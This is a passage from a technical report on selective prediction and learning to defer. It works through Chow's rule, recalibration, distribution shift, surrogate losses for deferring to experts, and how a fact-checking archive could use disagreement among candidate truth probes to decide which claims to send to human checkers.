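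Gaps for language models are of similar size. Rabanser and Papernot tested two versions of Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The smaller version had 59.6% accuracy and a gap of 0.107, and the larger had 74.5% and 0.082. The smaller model's gap was only 0.018 on the quarter of questions they classed as easiest, but 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. They attribute this difference to noise, though some of it probably reflects the model's lower accuracy on the hard questions, since the excess area also depends on accuracy. Under either explanation, a large gap doesn't prove that the score is bad.

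### Why recalibration cannot repair the ranking

A common remedy for overconfidence is recalibration, which adjusts the scores until, for example, answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. If the adjustment keeps the scores in the same order, it can't reduce ranking error, and the same hundred claims still go to the checkers.

The most widely used adjustment, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. This can change how questions rank by confidence when there are three or more labels, but not when there are two, because confidence then depends only on the difference between the two outputs. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with two questions, the first with raw outputs of −2, −3 and −3 and the second with 0, −0.1 and −3. At T = 1 the first has the higher confidence, 0.576 against 0.512, but at T = 3 the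 second does, 0.428 against 0.411. Such swaps are rare because they need finely balanced outputs.

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the same analysis, reports results on CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in a hundred categories. For a small network, temperature scaling cut the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy from 0.142 to 0.008 but barely changed the gap, which went from 0.086 to 0.085. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap to 0.065, because averaging changes which answers receive the highest confidence. For a larger network, ResNet-18, temperature scaling left the gap at 0.033 and averaging reduced it to 0.026.

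Recalibration is still worth doing if the archive uses Chow's rule, because that rule compares a probability with a penalty. Recalibration can also help if it treats the labels differently, as Fumera and colleagues do with their separate thresholds. Some adjustments make the ranking worse, such as sorting scores into a few bins and giving every answer in a bin the same value, which erases the order within each bin.

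Rabanser and Papernot also test for ranking error by training a second network to predict the first one's mistakes. It resembles the error predictor of Franc and colleagues but takes the first network's internal features as input. If it predicts errors better than the first network's confidence does, the confidence is missing information that the features contain. The second network helped little on CIFAR-10, but it clearly outperformed both plain and temperature-scaled confidence on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of car models. This is evidence that a model's internal state can improve a deferral rule, at least for images and when there are labelled errors to learn from.

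### When the questions change

All these guarantees assume that the labelled sample and the future questions are draws from the same population. (*LEC* assumes something slightly weaker, that shuffling the labelled and new questions together would make no difference.) The ImageNet experiment met this condition because Geifman and El-Yaniv split one collection of photographs at random. An archive can't meet it this way if its labelled claims are the ones that people were able to check.

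At the earlier threshold, the program answered 625 of the 1,000 labelled claims and made 17 errors. Suppose the answered claims were all either plain facts or popular beliefs, and the program was equally confident about both. It was wrong on 1% of the plain facts and 30% of the popular beliefs, since some popular beliefs are false. The archive then applies the same threshold to claims that nobody can check, and half of those the program answers are popular beliefs.

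| | Answered in the labelled sample | Errors | Answered among new claims | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain facts | 588 | 6 | 500 | about 5 |
| Popular beliefs | 37 | 11 | 500 | about 149 |
| Total | 625 | 17 (2.7%) | 1,000 | about 154 (15.4%) |

The real error rate is now three times the 5% limit, although the program, the score and the threshold have not changed. The archive would see no warning in the scores, and nobody can count the errors.

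Language models show the same effect on questions whose answers people can check. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) compares one guarantee for all questions with separate guarantees for groups of questions. When the mix shifted towards harder questions, the single guarantee failed in 31–39% of trials, while the separate ones stayed at or near the limit. But in one comparison, grouping by both subject and difficulty reduced the share of questions the model answered from 85% to 48%.

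*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) found less benefit from separate thresholds, because those calculated for changed questions were rarely stricter than the ordinary ones. Even its best rules exceeded a 10% risk limit in two or three of 27 tests. It recommends publishing the error rate and coverage that a system actually achieves after a change, along with the number of violations, because a system that defers every question never exceeds its limit.

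Thresholds sometimes transfer well. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds on one benchmark of long factual answers and applied them to another. The results were worse than on the original benchmark, but the error rates stayed broadly in line with the targets. Both benchmarks consist of facts that someone could verify, so this is little evidence that thresholds would transfer to claims nobody can verify.

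If the archive can tell popular beliefs from plain facts, it can certify a separate threshold for popular beliefs or reweight its sample to match the new mix. Both methods require labels for popular beliefs. The 37 in the sample are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, since 11 errors among them are consistent with a true rate from about 16% to 47%.

If the labelled sample contains no popular beliefs, a larger sample of the same kind won't help. Suppose two probes give identical labels on every claim that people can check, so the algorithm gives both the same bound. On 100 new claims, they disagree 30 times. Each claim is either true or false, so one probe is wrong in each of those 30 cases. Their error rates on the new claims therefore add up to at least 30%, and at least one probe has an error rate of 15% or more. This calculation needs no new labels, but the archive's old labels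 can't show which probe is wrong.

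## Learning when to defer to a particular expert

Chow's rule assigns the same cost to every deferral, regardless of how likely the person is to answer that question correctly. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) replaced this fixed cost with the loss from the person's decision.

They gave the example of a program that looks for melanoma and passes difficult cases to a doctor. The program is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment, so a rule based on its own uncertainty would pass those cases on. If the doctor is even worse at this, the program should answer despite its uncertainty. For illnesses the doctor knows well, the program should defer more often than its uncertainty alone would suggest.

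Madras and colleagues proved that the older approach is the special case in which the person has the same loss on every question. If the archive's checkers had a 6% chance of error on every claim, and the staff time for each check added 0.04 to the loss, c would be 0.1 throughout and Chow's rule would apply unchanged. Real checkers' error rates vary more by subject, since someone who knows the law may know little about chemistry.

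### The best rule for a machine and a person together

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, defined the system loss, which is the error rate of the machine and the person taken together. The formula keeps the notation for selective risk, where g(x) is 1 if the program answers and 0 if it defers, and adds m for the expert's label:

L = E[ g(x) · I(f(x) ≠ y) + (1 − g(x)) · I(m ≠ y) ]

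where I(·) is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Unlike selective risk, this average includes the deferred questions.

As in Chow's derivation, answering a question has an expected loss of 1 − p(x), where p(x) is the posterior probability of the most likely label. Deferring has an expected loss of 1 − e(x), where e(x) is the probability that the expert is right, given the information available to the program. The best rule is therefore to defer when e(x) is at least p(x), although either choice is equally good when the two are equal. This is Chow's rule with c equal to 1 − e(x), which varies from question to question. The expert can be more accurate than the best possible program because the expert can telephone a witness or open a file that the program has no access to.

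Suppose the archive's claims fall into four kinds:

| Kind of claim | Program right | Checker right | Errors removed by deferring 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular misconceptions | 60% | 45% | −15 |
| Local politics | 75% | 80% | 5 |
| Court cases | 85% | 98% | 13 |
| Chemical properties | 95% | 99% | 4 |

The program should answer questions about popular misconceptions itself, even though it is least certain about them, because deferring a hundred of them would add 15 errors. It should defer questions about chemical properties despite being very confident about them, because a checker with a handbook makes one error for every five the program makes.

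This assumes that the checker's mistakes are the only drawback of a check. If each check also has a fee, the system should defer only when the expert's accuracy exceeds the machine's by at least the fee, as *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) explains. With a fee of 0.1, only the court cases are worth deferring.

The same comparison shows which claims to defer when checks are limited. If the archive receives a hundred claims of each kind and can check a hundred in total, it should defer the court cases, where the gap between e(x) and p(x) is largest. If it instead deferred the claims the program was least confident about, it would defer the misconceptions and make more errors than if it had deferred nothing.

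### Deferral as an extra label

The archive doesn't know p(x) or e(x), so it has to learn the rule from examples. It can't train on the system loss directly, because that loss counts errors. A small change to the program's weights usually changes no decisions, so the count does not show which way to adjust them. Developers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth objective that stands in for the count. The usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the program gives to the true label.

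Mozannar and Sontag treated deferral as one more label. A program with K labels produces K + 1 scores, s₁ to s_K for the labels and s_⊥ for deferral, and picks the option with the highest score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one:

q_k = exp(s_k) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K) + exp(s_⊥))

For a training question with true label y and expert label m, the loss is

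ℓ = −log q_y − I(m = y) · log q_⊥

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The second appears only when the expert got the question right, and it shrinks as the share for deferral grows.

To see why minimising this loss gives the best rule, take all the questions that look identical to the machine. Label k is correct on a fraction p_k of them and the expert is right on a fraction e, so the average loss is

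−p₁ log q₁ − … − p_K log q_K − e log q_⊥

Each option has a weight (p_k for a label, e for deferral) and a share q. Moving a sliver of share from one option to another lowers the loss whenever the receiving option has the higher ratio of weight to share. At the minimum, then, the ratio is the same for every option. Since the weights add up to 1 + e, the shares must be

q_k = p_k / (1 + e) and q_⊥ = e / (1 + e)

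The shares all have the same denominator, so deferral has the largest share exactly when e is larger than every p_k. For a court case with label probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15 and a checker who is right 98% of the time, the shares are 0.43 and 0.08 for the labels and 0.49 for deferral, so the program defers. For a misconception with label probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 and a checker who is right 45% of the time, the shares are 0.41 and 0.28 for the labels and 0.31 for deferral, so the program answers.

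A surrogate loss is consistent, or Bayes-consistent, if minimising it over all possible functions also minimises the error count. Mozannar and Sontag proved that their loss has this property. The guarantee assumes that the program can represent any function and that training reaches the loss's true minimum over every question the program could receive.

A program that doesn't fully minimize the loss can make good decisions but give useless probabilities. The formulas above imply that the expert's accuracy is q_⊥ / (1 − q_⊥), so a deferral share of 0.6 would imply that the checker is 150% accurate. Verma and Nalisnick pointed out this problem in 2022 and proposed a consistent loss that scores each option separately, which keeps the estimate between 0 and 1. The archive would need such an estimate to rank claims by how many errors a check would remove.

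A fee for each check causes a different problem. In the general form of Mozannar and Sontag's loss, each option's weight is the highest cost of any option minus its own cost. Suppose the fee is 0.1 and the expert is wrong. Deferring then costs 1.1, a wrong label costs 1 and the true label costs 0, so the true label has a weight of 1.1 and each wrong label a weight of 0.1. With two labels, the true label's target share is 92%. With a hundred labels it is only 10%, because the 99 wrong labels have a combined weight of 9.9. *When More Experts Hurt* describes this flattening as a cause of underfitting, in which the program learns the labels poorly.

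### Why training the machine first can fail

The archive could avoid the extra label by training the program on its own, training a second program to predict when the checker is right, and deferring when the checker's estimated probability of being right is higher than the program's. With unlimited data and unrestricted functions, this method is also consistent. Mozannar and Sontag showed how it can fail when the program can only draw straight boundaries, as a linear probe does.

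Their example has two groups of questions. The expert answers the larger group perfectly, but no straight boundary separates that group's labels. In the smaller group, a straight boundary works about as well as any boundary could, and another straight boundary separates the two groups. Training a program on all the questions without considering the expert minimizes its total errors, which probably produces a boundary that suits neither group. It is better to fit the program to the smaller group only and defer the larger group to the expert.

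A simpler version shows the size of the loss. Suppose the program sees one number x for each claim and can choose only a cutoff and which side of it to label "true". There are 400 sports claims, with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, which are true when x is above 0.5. There are also 600 legal claims, with x spread evenly between 1 and 2, which are true when x is below 1.5. The checkers are always right about legal claims and guess on sports claims. For now, the archive has no limit on checks.

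Trained alone, the program does best by labelling everything below 1.5 "true". It gets all the legal claims right and the 200 sports claims below 0.5 wrong. The best deferral cutoff for this program sends those 200 claims to the checkers, who guess and get about 100 wrong. If the archive trains labelling and deferral together, the program can label everything above 0.5 "true" and defer everything above 1. The program is then right about every sports claim, and the checkers are right about every legal claim.

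Joint training also makes the program less accurate on days without checkers, when it would label every legal claim "true" and get 300 of them wrong. The program trained alone would make only its 200 errors on sport. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this weakness in *Who Should Predict?* and offer an extra term in the loss that keeps the program learning from the questions it defers. Joint training may also be impractical for an organisation that has spent days training its program and cannot repeat the work, as Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) point out in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*. An archive that puts small probes on an existing language model can retrain the probes with little compute.

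Joint training with the extra-label loss doesn't automatically solve the two-group problem either. Mozannar and Sontag generated 200 random versions of the problem, and their loss, as given above, did no better than separate training. It did about six percentage points better once they dropped the first term for questions the expert had answered correctly, so that the program was no longer trained to answer them.

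### Which guarantee matters

Researchers then disagreed about what a surrogate loss should guarantee. Consistency is a guarantee about programs that can represent any function, so it doesn't cover one that can only draw straight boundaries. Mozannar and Sontag therefore also considered a guarantee for limited programs, called realizable consistency. A loss has this property if, whenever the limited class contains a program and deferral rule that together make no errors, minimising the loss within that class always leads to such a pair.

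A loss can be consistent without being realizable-consistent, or the reverse. Madras and colleagues multiplied the program's loss by the probability of answering and the expert's loss by the probability of deferring. Mozannar and Sontag proved that a version of this loss for many labels is realizable-consistent but not consistent. When they trained an image classifier with it, the classifier learned never to defer, because its loss on the training images fell towards zero while the expert's stayed the same. They took this as a hint that consistency over all functions was the crucial property.

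Mozannar and colleagues gave evidence for the opposite view three years later. They generated data for which an error-free linear pair existed, but every earlier method they tried, including the consistent losses, failed to find a good one. They also proved that even when an error-free linear pair exists, no efficient algorithm can always find a linear pair with an error rate noticeably below one half, unless NP = RP, which most researchers believe is false.

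The proof uses an expert who always answers "false". The system then answers "true" only if the program keeps the question and labels it "true", so two linear conditions must hold at once. An algorithm that found a good pair would therefore also find two linear conditions that together reproduce a given set of labels, which Khot and Saket had already shown to be hard.

Mozannar and colleagues proposed a new loss:

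ℓ = −2 log( q_y + I(m = y) · q_⊥ )

When the expert is wrong, the new loss is twice the ordinary cross-entropy. When the expert is right, it adds together the shares for the true label and for deferral, so the program can choose either without penalty. Suppose the expert gets a question right, and the program gives deferral a share of 0.98 and the true label a share of 0.01. The 2020 loss is about 4.6, almost all of it a penalty for the true label's low share, even though the program has handed the question over. Its minimum on such a question is 1.39, when the true label and deferral each have half the share. The new loss is 0.02 and can fall to zero.

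They proved that the new loss is realizable-consistent for linear models and for common neural networks. However, training can stop at a point that is only locally optimal. A convex loss would avoid this problem, but their hardness result rules out one that provably solves the linear case. For datasets of moderate size, they also formulated an exact search for the best linear pair. They could not determine whether their loss was also consistent over all functions, and they left open the problem of finding a loss with both properties.

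Mao and colleagues answered a simpler form of the question, in which deferral has a fixed penalty and no expert makes mistakes, by giving the program a separate deferral function. They also showed a limit of the extra label. A program with an extra label defers when the deferral score is higher than every label score, so with two labels and linear scores, the deferred region has to satisfy two linear conditions. In their example, the labels are random on one side of a straight line and predictable on the other, and the best rule defers everything on the random side. A separate linear function can do this, but linear scores with an extra label can't do it while also labelling the remaining questions correctly.

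The same three researchers then settled the original question, with an expert who can be wrong. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, proved that the 2023 loss has both properties. It belongs to a family

ℓ = I(m ≠ y) · Ψ(q_y) + I(m = y) · Ψ(q_y + q_⊥)

where Ψ is a function that falls as its input rises. With Ψ(t) = −log t, this is the 2023 loss without the factor of two. With Ψ(t) = 1 − t, both guarantees also hold for general deferral costs, including fees, once the cost of deferring takes the place of I(m ≠ y).

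They also calculated how much imperfect training can raise the error rate. If the model is unrestricted and the logarithmic loss is t above its minimum, the system's error rate is at most √(2t) above the best possible. To be sure of coming within two percentage points of the best, the archive would have to train to within 0.0002 of the minimum loss. With Ψ(t) = 1 − t and two labels, the bound is 3t, so training to within about 0.0067 of the minimum would be enough.

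Similar bounds hold for limited models, with a correction term. In ordinary classification such a bound implies realizable consistency, but in learning to defer it does not. The 2020 loss has such a bound, but minimizing it can still miss an error-free pair. The loss reaches its minimum only if the true label gets a large share even on questions the program defers. A limited model can't always give it that share, and the correction term allows for the shortfall.

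Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended these guarantees to several experts, though some of those results need extra assumptions. They also extended them to the case where the program is already trained and only the deferral rule is left to learn. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) describes this as the most general consistency analysis of learning to defer so far.

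One loss can therefore have both guarantees, but neither covers the archive's likely situation. Linear probes are a limited model, so consistency over all functions doesn't apply. Realizable consistency assumes that some pair makes no errors, but the checkers and the program both make mistakes on some claims. Mozannar and colleagues tried a synthetic case like this with 1,000 training questions, where the best linear pair would have erred on about 7.5% of questions. Their exact search had an error rate of 11.2%, compared with 17.8% for their new loss and 21.4% for the best earlier method.

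A consistent loss can also train a model badly. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) examines the extra-label approach with several experts, each with its own label. When six of eight experts are right about a question, the 2020 loss makes that question count seven times as much in training as ordinary cross-entropy would. Questions that most experts get right tend to be easy, so training concentrates on the questions where the choice between machine and expert matters least. Montreuil and colleagues instead estimate the label probabilities in one part of the program and each expert's accuracy in a separate part, then compare them. Their estimates are correct for an unrestricted model, but the part that learns the labels trains on every question, including those that experts will answer. A strictly linear program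 of this kind would have the same trouble as the program trained alone in the two-group example.

### Extensions from 2026

All the losses so far treat e(x) as fixed, although people tire. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared) fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. In the paper's method, the expert's accuracy depends on time, and a recurrent network, which carries information from one question to the next, adjusts the deferral score according to whether the expert's recent answers were right. The system learns whether an answer was right only when it deferred the question and someone later verified the answer. Until the next verified answer, it keeps using the last verified result.

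Waiting time can also affect when to defer. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that sends questions to experts with a queue. Its rule defers a question when the expected cost of the model's error exceeds the cost of another review, including the extra waiting it causes. The model might therefore defer a question when the queue is short but answer it when the queue is long. The system also has to learn how reliable the model is at each confidence level, which it can do only from reviewed questions. It starts with pessimistic estimates because otherwise a few lucky answers at one level could lead it to stop requesting reviews there, and it would never correct its estimate.

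An expert whose answers are wrong in a predictable way can still be useful. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that follows daily changes well but always forecasts too high. A constant error of 3 degrees adds 9 to the average squared error, and subtracting 3 from every forecast removes that addition. The paper's system chooses a correction function before it asks for the forecast, then applies the function to the answer. The method is for numerical predictions, and the equivalent for true/false claims would be to reverse the answers of a checker who is usually wrong about some kind of claim.

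The system may also be able to improve the expert's answer by supplying more information beforehand. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, the system picks an expert and a source of advice together, before seeing the advice. Suppose one checker errs on 20% of a certain kind of claim, or on 8% after a search of court records, while a colleague errs on 15% with or without the search. Without the search, the colleague is the better choice. If an error counts as 1 and the search as 0.05, the first checker's expected loss with the search is 0.13, against 0.15 for the colleague, so the system should run the search and send the claim to the first checker.

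### Questions that carry two labels

Learning any of these rules requires the archive to include questions with both a true answer and the expert's answer, obtained from separate sources. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of chest X-rays, where the true label might be the consensus of three or more radiologists and the expert's label the reading of one radiologist who took no part in the consensus.

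If an archive saved effort by treating its checkers' past decisions as the truth, the expert's label would match the true label on every training claim, so e(x) would be 1 everywhere. Without a fee or a limit on checks, the learned rule would defer every claim, and the data would contain no evidence that the checkers make mistakes. Saketos and colleagues make the same assumption explicitly in their queueing model, where experts are always right and each review reveals the true answer.

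Collecting both labels for a large dataset is expensive, but the archive doesn't need both for every claim. The loss depends only on whether the expert was right, not on which label they chose. Mozannar and Sontag used this in an experiment where every image had a true label but only a small part of the collection had human labels. They trained a model on that part to predict when the person would be wrong, used its predictions for the remaining images, and trained the deferral rule on the whole collection. Madras and colleagues suggest that the answers could also come from many people instead of the particular expert who will receive the questions, provided people tend to make similar mistakes.

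The archive also needs enough examples of the checkers making mistakes. If they are wrong about 5% of claims, a thousand claims with both labels contain only about 50 mistakes to learn from. The error bound Mozannar and Sontag proved for joint training therefore depends on both the sample size and the expected number of expert mistakes in the sample.

When nobody can settle a claim, the archive can record the checker's answer but has no true answer to compare it with, so the claim adds nothing to the archive's estimate of how often the checkers are right.

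## Disagreement among candidate truth features as the signal to defer

Chow's rule and the learned deferral rules both need the probability that the machine's answer is wrong. An archive with several probes does not have this number. Each probe has passed every check the archive could run, but the probes label some new claims differently, so they cannot all be tracking the truth. The archive can give each probe a candidate weight, the probability that it is the one that tracks the truth, and use these weights to calculate the probability that any answer is wrong. The derivation below, which is original to this report, applies Chow's argument to weighted candidates.

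### Chow's rule with weighted candidates

Suppose there are K candidates with weights w₁ to w_K, and w₀ is the probability that none of them tracks the truth. Exactly one of these possibilities holds, so the weights add up to 1. If candidate i tracks the truth, an answer is wrong whenever candidate i gives a different label. If no candidate does, the answer has some other chance of being wrong, e₀, which can vary from claim to claim. The risk of giving answer a is therefore

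r(a) = (total weight of the candidates whose label is not a) + w₀ · e₀(a)

The program calculates the risk r of answering "true" and of answering "false", picks the answer with the lower risk, and defers the claim if that risk is above c.

If three probes, A, B and C, have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with no weight left for "none", the best answer is always A's label, because A has more than half the weight. The risk of that answer is 0 when all three agree, 0.1 when only C differs, 0.3 when only B differs, and 0.4 when both B and C differ from A.

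On a typical day, suppose the three probes agree on 800 of the archive's thousand claims. C alone differs on 100 claims, B alone on 60 and A alone on 40. The rule then gives these results:

| Deferral cost c | Claims to defer | Number deferred | Expected errors among the rest | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | any disagreement | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.15 | B or A differs alone | 100 | 10 | 1.1% |
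| 0.35 | A differs alone | 40 | 28 | 2.9% |
| 0.45 | none | 0 | 44 | 4.4% |

Deferring on any disagreement, the natural policy for a cautious archive, matches Chow's rule only when c, the loss from each check, is below the smallest weight, here 0.1. At c = 0.15, deferring all 200 disputed claims gives a total loss of 30. Deferring only the 100 riskier ones gives 25, of which 15 comes from the checks and 10 from expected errors. If Burns is right that about three bits remain, the archive might have eight equally likely candidates, each with a weight of 0.125. It should then publish a claim on which seven agree and one differs, unless c is below 0.125.

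### A curve with only a few steps

A confidence score can take thousands of values, so the archive can move its threshold and defer almost any number of claims. Three probes that answer only "true" or "false" produce at most four levels of risk. The risk–coverage curve then has steps, and the archive can defer only 0, 40, 100 or 200 claims. If its checkers have time for 70, the rule sends them the 40 claims on which A differs alone, but it gives no way to choose 30 of the next 60. The archive would have to choose at random, as Chow did for equally risky questions, or use another signal to rank claims with the same level of risk.

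More candidate probes give more levels of risk at which to set the deferral threshold. With two labels, K probes can split into two sides in 2ᴷ⁻¹ ways, which is 4 for three probes and 128 for eight. With only two probes, the archive can either defer every disagreement or defer nothing. If the probes are equally likely, there are fewer levels, because risk then depends only on the size of the minority. Eight such probes have five levels instead of 128.

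The archive should assign weights to possible answers to the question "which feature is the truth?", not to individual probes. Suppose it has extracted twenty probes that track popular opinion and one that tracks truth. If every probe has equal weight, popular opinion gets 95% of the total because the search found it twenty times. This could easily happen, since Roger obtained twenty perpendicular directions with almost the same accuracy, and Burns replied that many directions can correspond to a single feature. Probes that give the same labels on nearly every claim should share one weight.

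### When none of the candidates tracks the truth

Now suppose the archive puts the probability that none of its probes tracks the truth at 0.2, and scales the weights of A, B and C down by the same factor, to 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08. Suppose also that if none tracks the truth, each answer is equally likely to be right or wrong. A unanimous answer then has a risk of 0.1 instead of 0. The risk is 0.18 when only C differs, 0.34 when only B does and 0.42 when only A does.

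At c = 0.05, the rule now defers all thousand claims, including the 800 on which the probes agree. At c = 0.15, it defers every claim on which the probes disagree, whereas with no weight on "none" it published those on which only C differed. The archive can't learn any of this from a disagreement signal, because the probes' labels are the same as before and a unanimous claim gets the lowest possible disagreement score whether the weight on "none" is 0 or 0.9.

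In this example the "none" weight adds the same 0.1 to every claim's risk, so it changes how many claims to defer but not their order. The order also changes if e₀, the chance of error, depends on the claim. Probes that all track popular opinion would be right about most plain facts and wrong about most popular misconceptions. If e₀ is 0.05 for a plain fact and 0.9 for a misconception, a plain fact on which only C differs has a risk of 0.09, while a misconception on which all three probes agree has a risk of 0.18. The disagreement signal would defer the plain fact first, although the misconception is riskier.

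The archive can lower the "none" weight only by checking some claims on which the probes agree. In this simple model, if a reliable checker finds one error among them, none of the probes tracks the truth. Each claim that turns out right lowers the "none" weight, but only slightly when e₀ is low, because the probes were likely to get that claim right anyway. If e₀ is 0.5, five correct results in a row reduce the weight from 0.2 to less than 0.01. If the checked claims are plain facts and e₀ is 0.05, the same five results reduce it only to 0.16.

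### Doubt that the candidates share

Real probes give probabilities, and a probe that tracks the truth can still be unsure about a particular claim. In that case the archive multiplies each probe's probability of "true" by its weight and adds the results. This combined probability p̄ replaces the posterior probability in Chow's rule, so the risk of the best answer is the smaller of p̄ and 1 − p̄.

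Researchers who work with ensembles, sets of separately trained models that do the same task, have a standard way to divide the uncertainty in such a mixture. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, derived it for neural networks, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes it as standard in selective prediction and several related fields. It measures uncertainty by entropy, H, which for a true/false claim is 0 bits when the probability is 0 or 1 and 1 bit when it is 0.5. Written with weights, the split is

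H(p̄) = Σ wᵢ H(pᵢ) + D

The sum on the right is the candidates' average own doubt. D is their disagreement, which is what remains of the total uncertainty after subtracting that average. The table shows four claims for two equally weighted probes:

| Outputs of the two probes | Combined probability | Total uncertainty | Own doubt | Disagreement | Risk of the best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
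| 0.97 and 0.03 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 0.97 and 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.03 |

A rule based only on disagreement misses any doubt the candidates share, so it treats the claim with two outputs of 0.5 as no riskier than the claim with two outputs of 0.97, although the first has a 50% chance of error and the second a 3% chance. Total uncertainty includes this shared doubt. With two labels, it rises and falls with the risk of the best answer, so it is a proper rejection score in the sense of Franc and colleagues, as long as the weights are right.

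The archive might still want to know which kind of uncertainty it has, because the two kinds have different remedies. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) uses the example of a picture that could show either a rabbit or a duck. If a network gives each label a probability of 0.5, people may be evenly split on the picture, or the network may have seen too little data and would settle on one label with more training. If people are evenly split, one more person's label is close to a coin toss. Likewise, if the archive's probes all give 0.5, the claim may be too vague for a checker to settle. If one probe gives 0.97 and another 0.03, a checker's verdict would help show which probe to trust.

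*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) criticizes the entropy split, finding that it behaves oddly in several settings and questioning whether total uncertainty should divide into two parts that add up. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists some of its faults, including that the disagreement term is not highest under complete ignorance. For example, candidates spread evenly over every probability from 0 to 1 give a term of 0.28 bits, while two candidates certain of opposite answers give 1 bit. The paper also cites evidence that existing estimates of the term do little better than chance when the questions themselves are noisy, and it measures uncertainty by variance instead. Depeweg and colleagues also gave a variance version. For outputs of 0.97 and 0.03, it divides a total of 0.25 into 0.03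 from the candidates' own doubt and 0.22 from disagreement. Like the entropy version, it gives zero disagreement for two outputs of 0.5, so switching to variance still leaves shared doubt out of the disagreement term.

### Errors that come together

With one confidence score, a 10% risk on each of a hundred claims usually leads to about ten errors. With weighted candidates, the risks can all depend on the same fact. If the archive publishes a hundred claims against probe C, which has a 10% chance of tracking the truth, there is a 10% chance that all hundred labels are wrong and, with no weight on "none", a 90% chance that all are right. The average is still ten errors, but the actual number is either zero or a hundred. If the errors were independent, the chance of having none would be about one in 38,000.

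*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with coins. One person believes that a coin lands heads two times in three. Another believes that it always lands the same way, with a probability of 2/3 that it is always heads and 1/3 that it is always tails. Both give tails a probability of 1/3 on any single toss, but the first gives ten tails in a row a probability of 1 in 59,049, while the second still gives it 1/3. Comparing their predictions for single tosses therefore cannot distinguish the two beliefs.

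This matters for an archive that has promised a limit on its error rate. At c = 0.15, it answers 900 claims with an average selective risk of 1.1%, well below its limit of 5%. But if it publishes all 900 before any checks come back, there is a 10% chance that 100 of them are wrong, an error rate of 11%. To be 95% sure of staying within the limit, it can publish only 42 of the 100 claims on which C alone differs, since 42 errors among 842 answers is just under 5%. The algorithm of Geifman and El-Yaniv would not detect this risk if the archive ran it only on claims where the probes agreed.

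### What a deferred answer teaches

When errors on disputed claims occur together, one check can correct many of them. Suppose the checker is perfect and one of the three probes tracks the truth. The archive first sends the checker a claim on which A disagrees with both B and C. There is a 60% chance that the checker's answer matches A's, in which case the archive can use A's labels for all 200 disputed claims. Otherwise, it sends a claim on which B and C differ and uses the labels of whichever probe matches the checker's answer. This removes all 44 expected errors with an average of 1.4 checks. Chow's rule, which considers each claim separately, would have required 200 checks at c = 0.05.

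The combination of claims in a batch also matters. If the archive sends two claims at once and picks the two riskiest, both will be claims on which A alone differs, and the second answer will add nothing to the first. Sending one such claim and one on which B alone differs would identify the right probe with certainty. Wen, Osband and colleagues describe a similar problem for a service that recommends two films to a viewer who belongs to one of two types. Recommending the two films with the highest individual chances of being liked leaves a more than 10% chance that the viewer likes neither, whereas with one film suited to each type, the viewer will almost certainly like at least one.

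Checkers make mistakes, so an answer shifts the weights without settling them. Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that the checker would give that answer if the candidate tracked the truth, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose the checker is right 90% of the time and sides with B on a claim where B disagrees with A and C. The rule multiplies A's weight of 0.6 and C's weight of 0.1 by 0.1, and B's weight of 0.3 by 0.9. After rescaling, A has 0.18, B has 0.79 and C has 0.03, so the archive should now follow B instead of A.

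The simplest case has two candidates at even odds. Suppose the checker's answers are again 90% reliable and the archive sets c at 0.05, counting only the checker's time. On the first claim where the candidates differ, either answer has a risk of 0.5, so the archive defers. The checker's answer raises the matching candidate's weight to 0.9. On the next disputed claim, that candidate's label has a risk of 0.1, which is still above c, so the archive defers again. If the second answer supports the same candidate, the odds are 81 to 1 and the risk falls to 0.012, so the archive can stop deferring and use that candidate's labels. If the two answers conflict, the weights return to 0.5 each and the process starts again. The archive needs 2.4 checks on average before it can stop deferring.

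The number of checks needed rises quickly as the answers become less reliable. At 60% reliability, one candidate needs a lead of eight answers before its risk falls below 0.05, which takes about 37 checks on average. At 50%, the answers carry no information. All these figures also assume that the checker's mistakes are independent and do not favour either candidate, which would be false if one candidate tracked what people believe.

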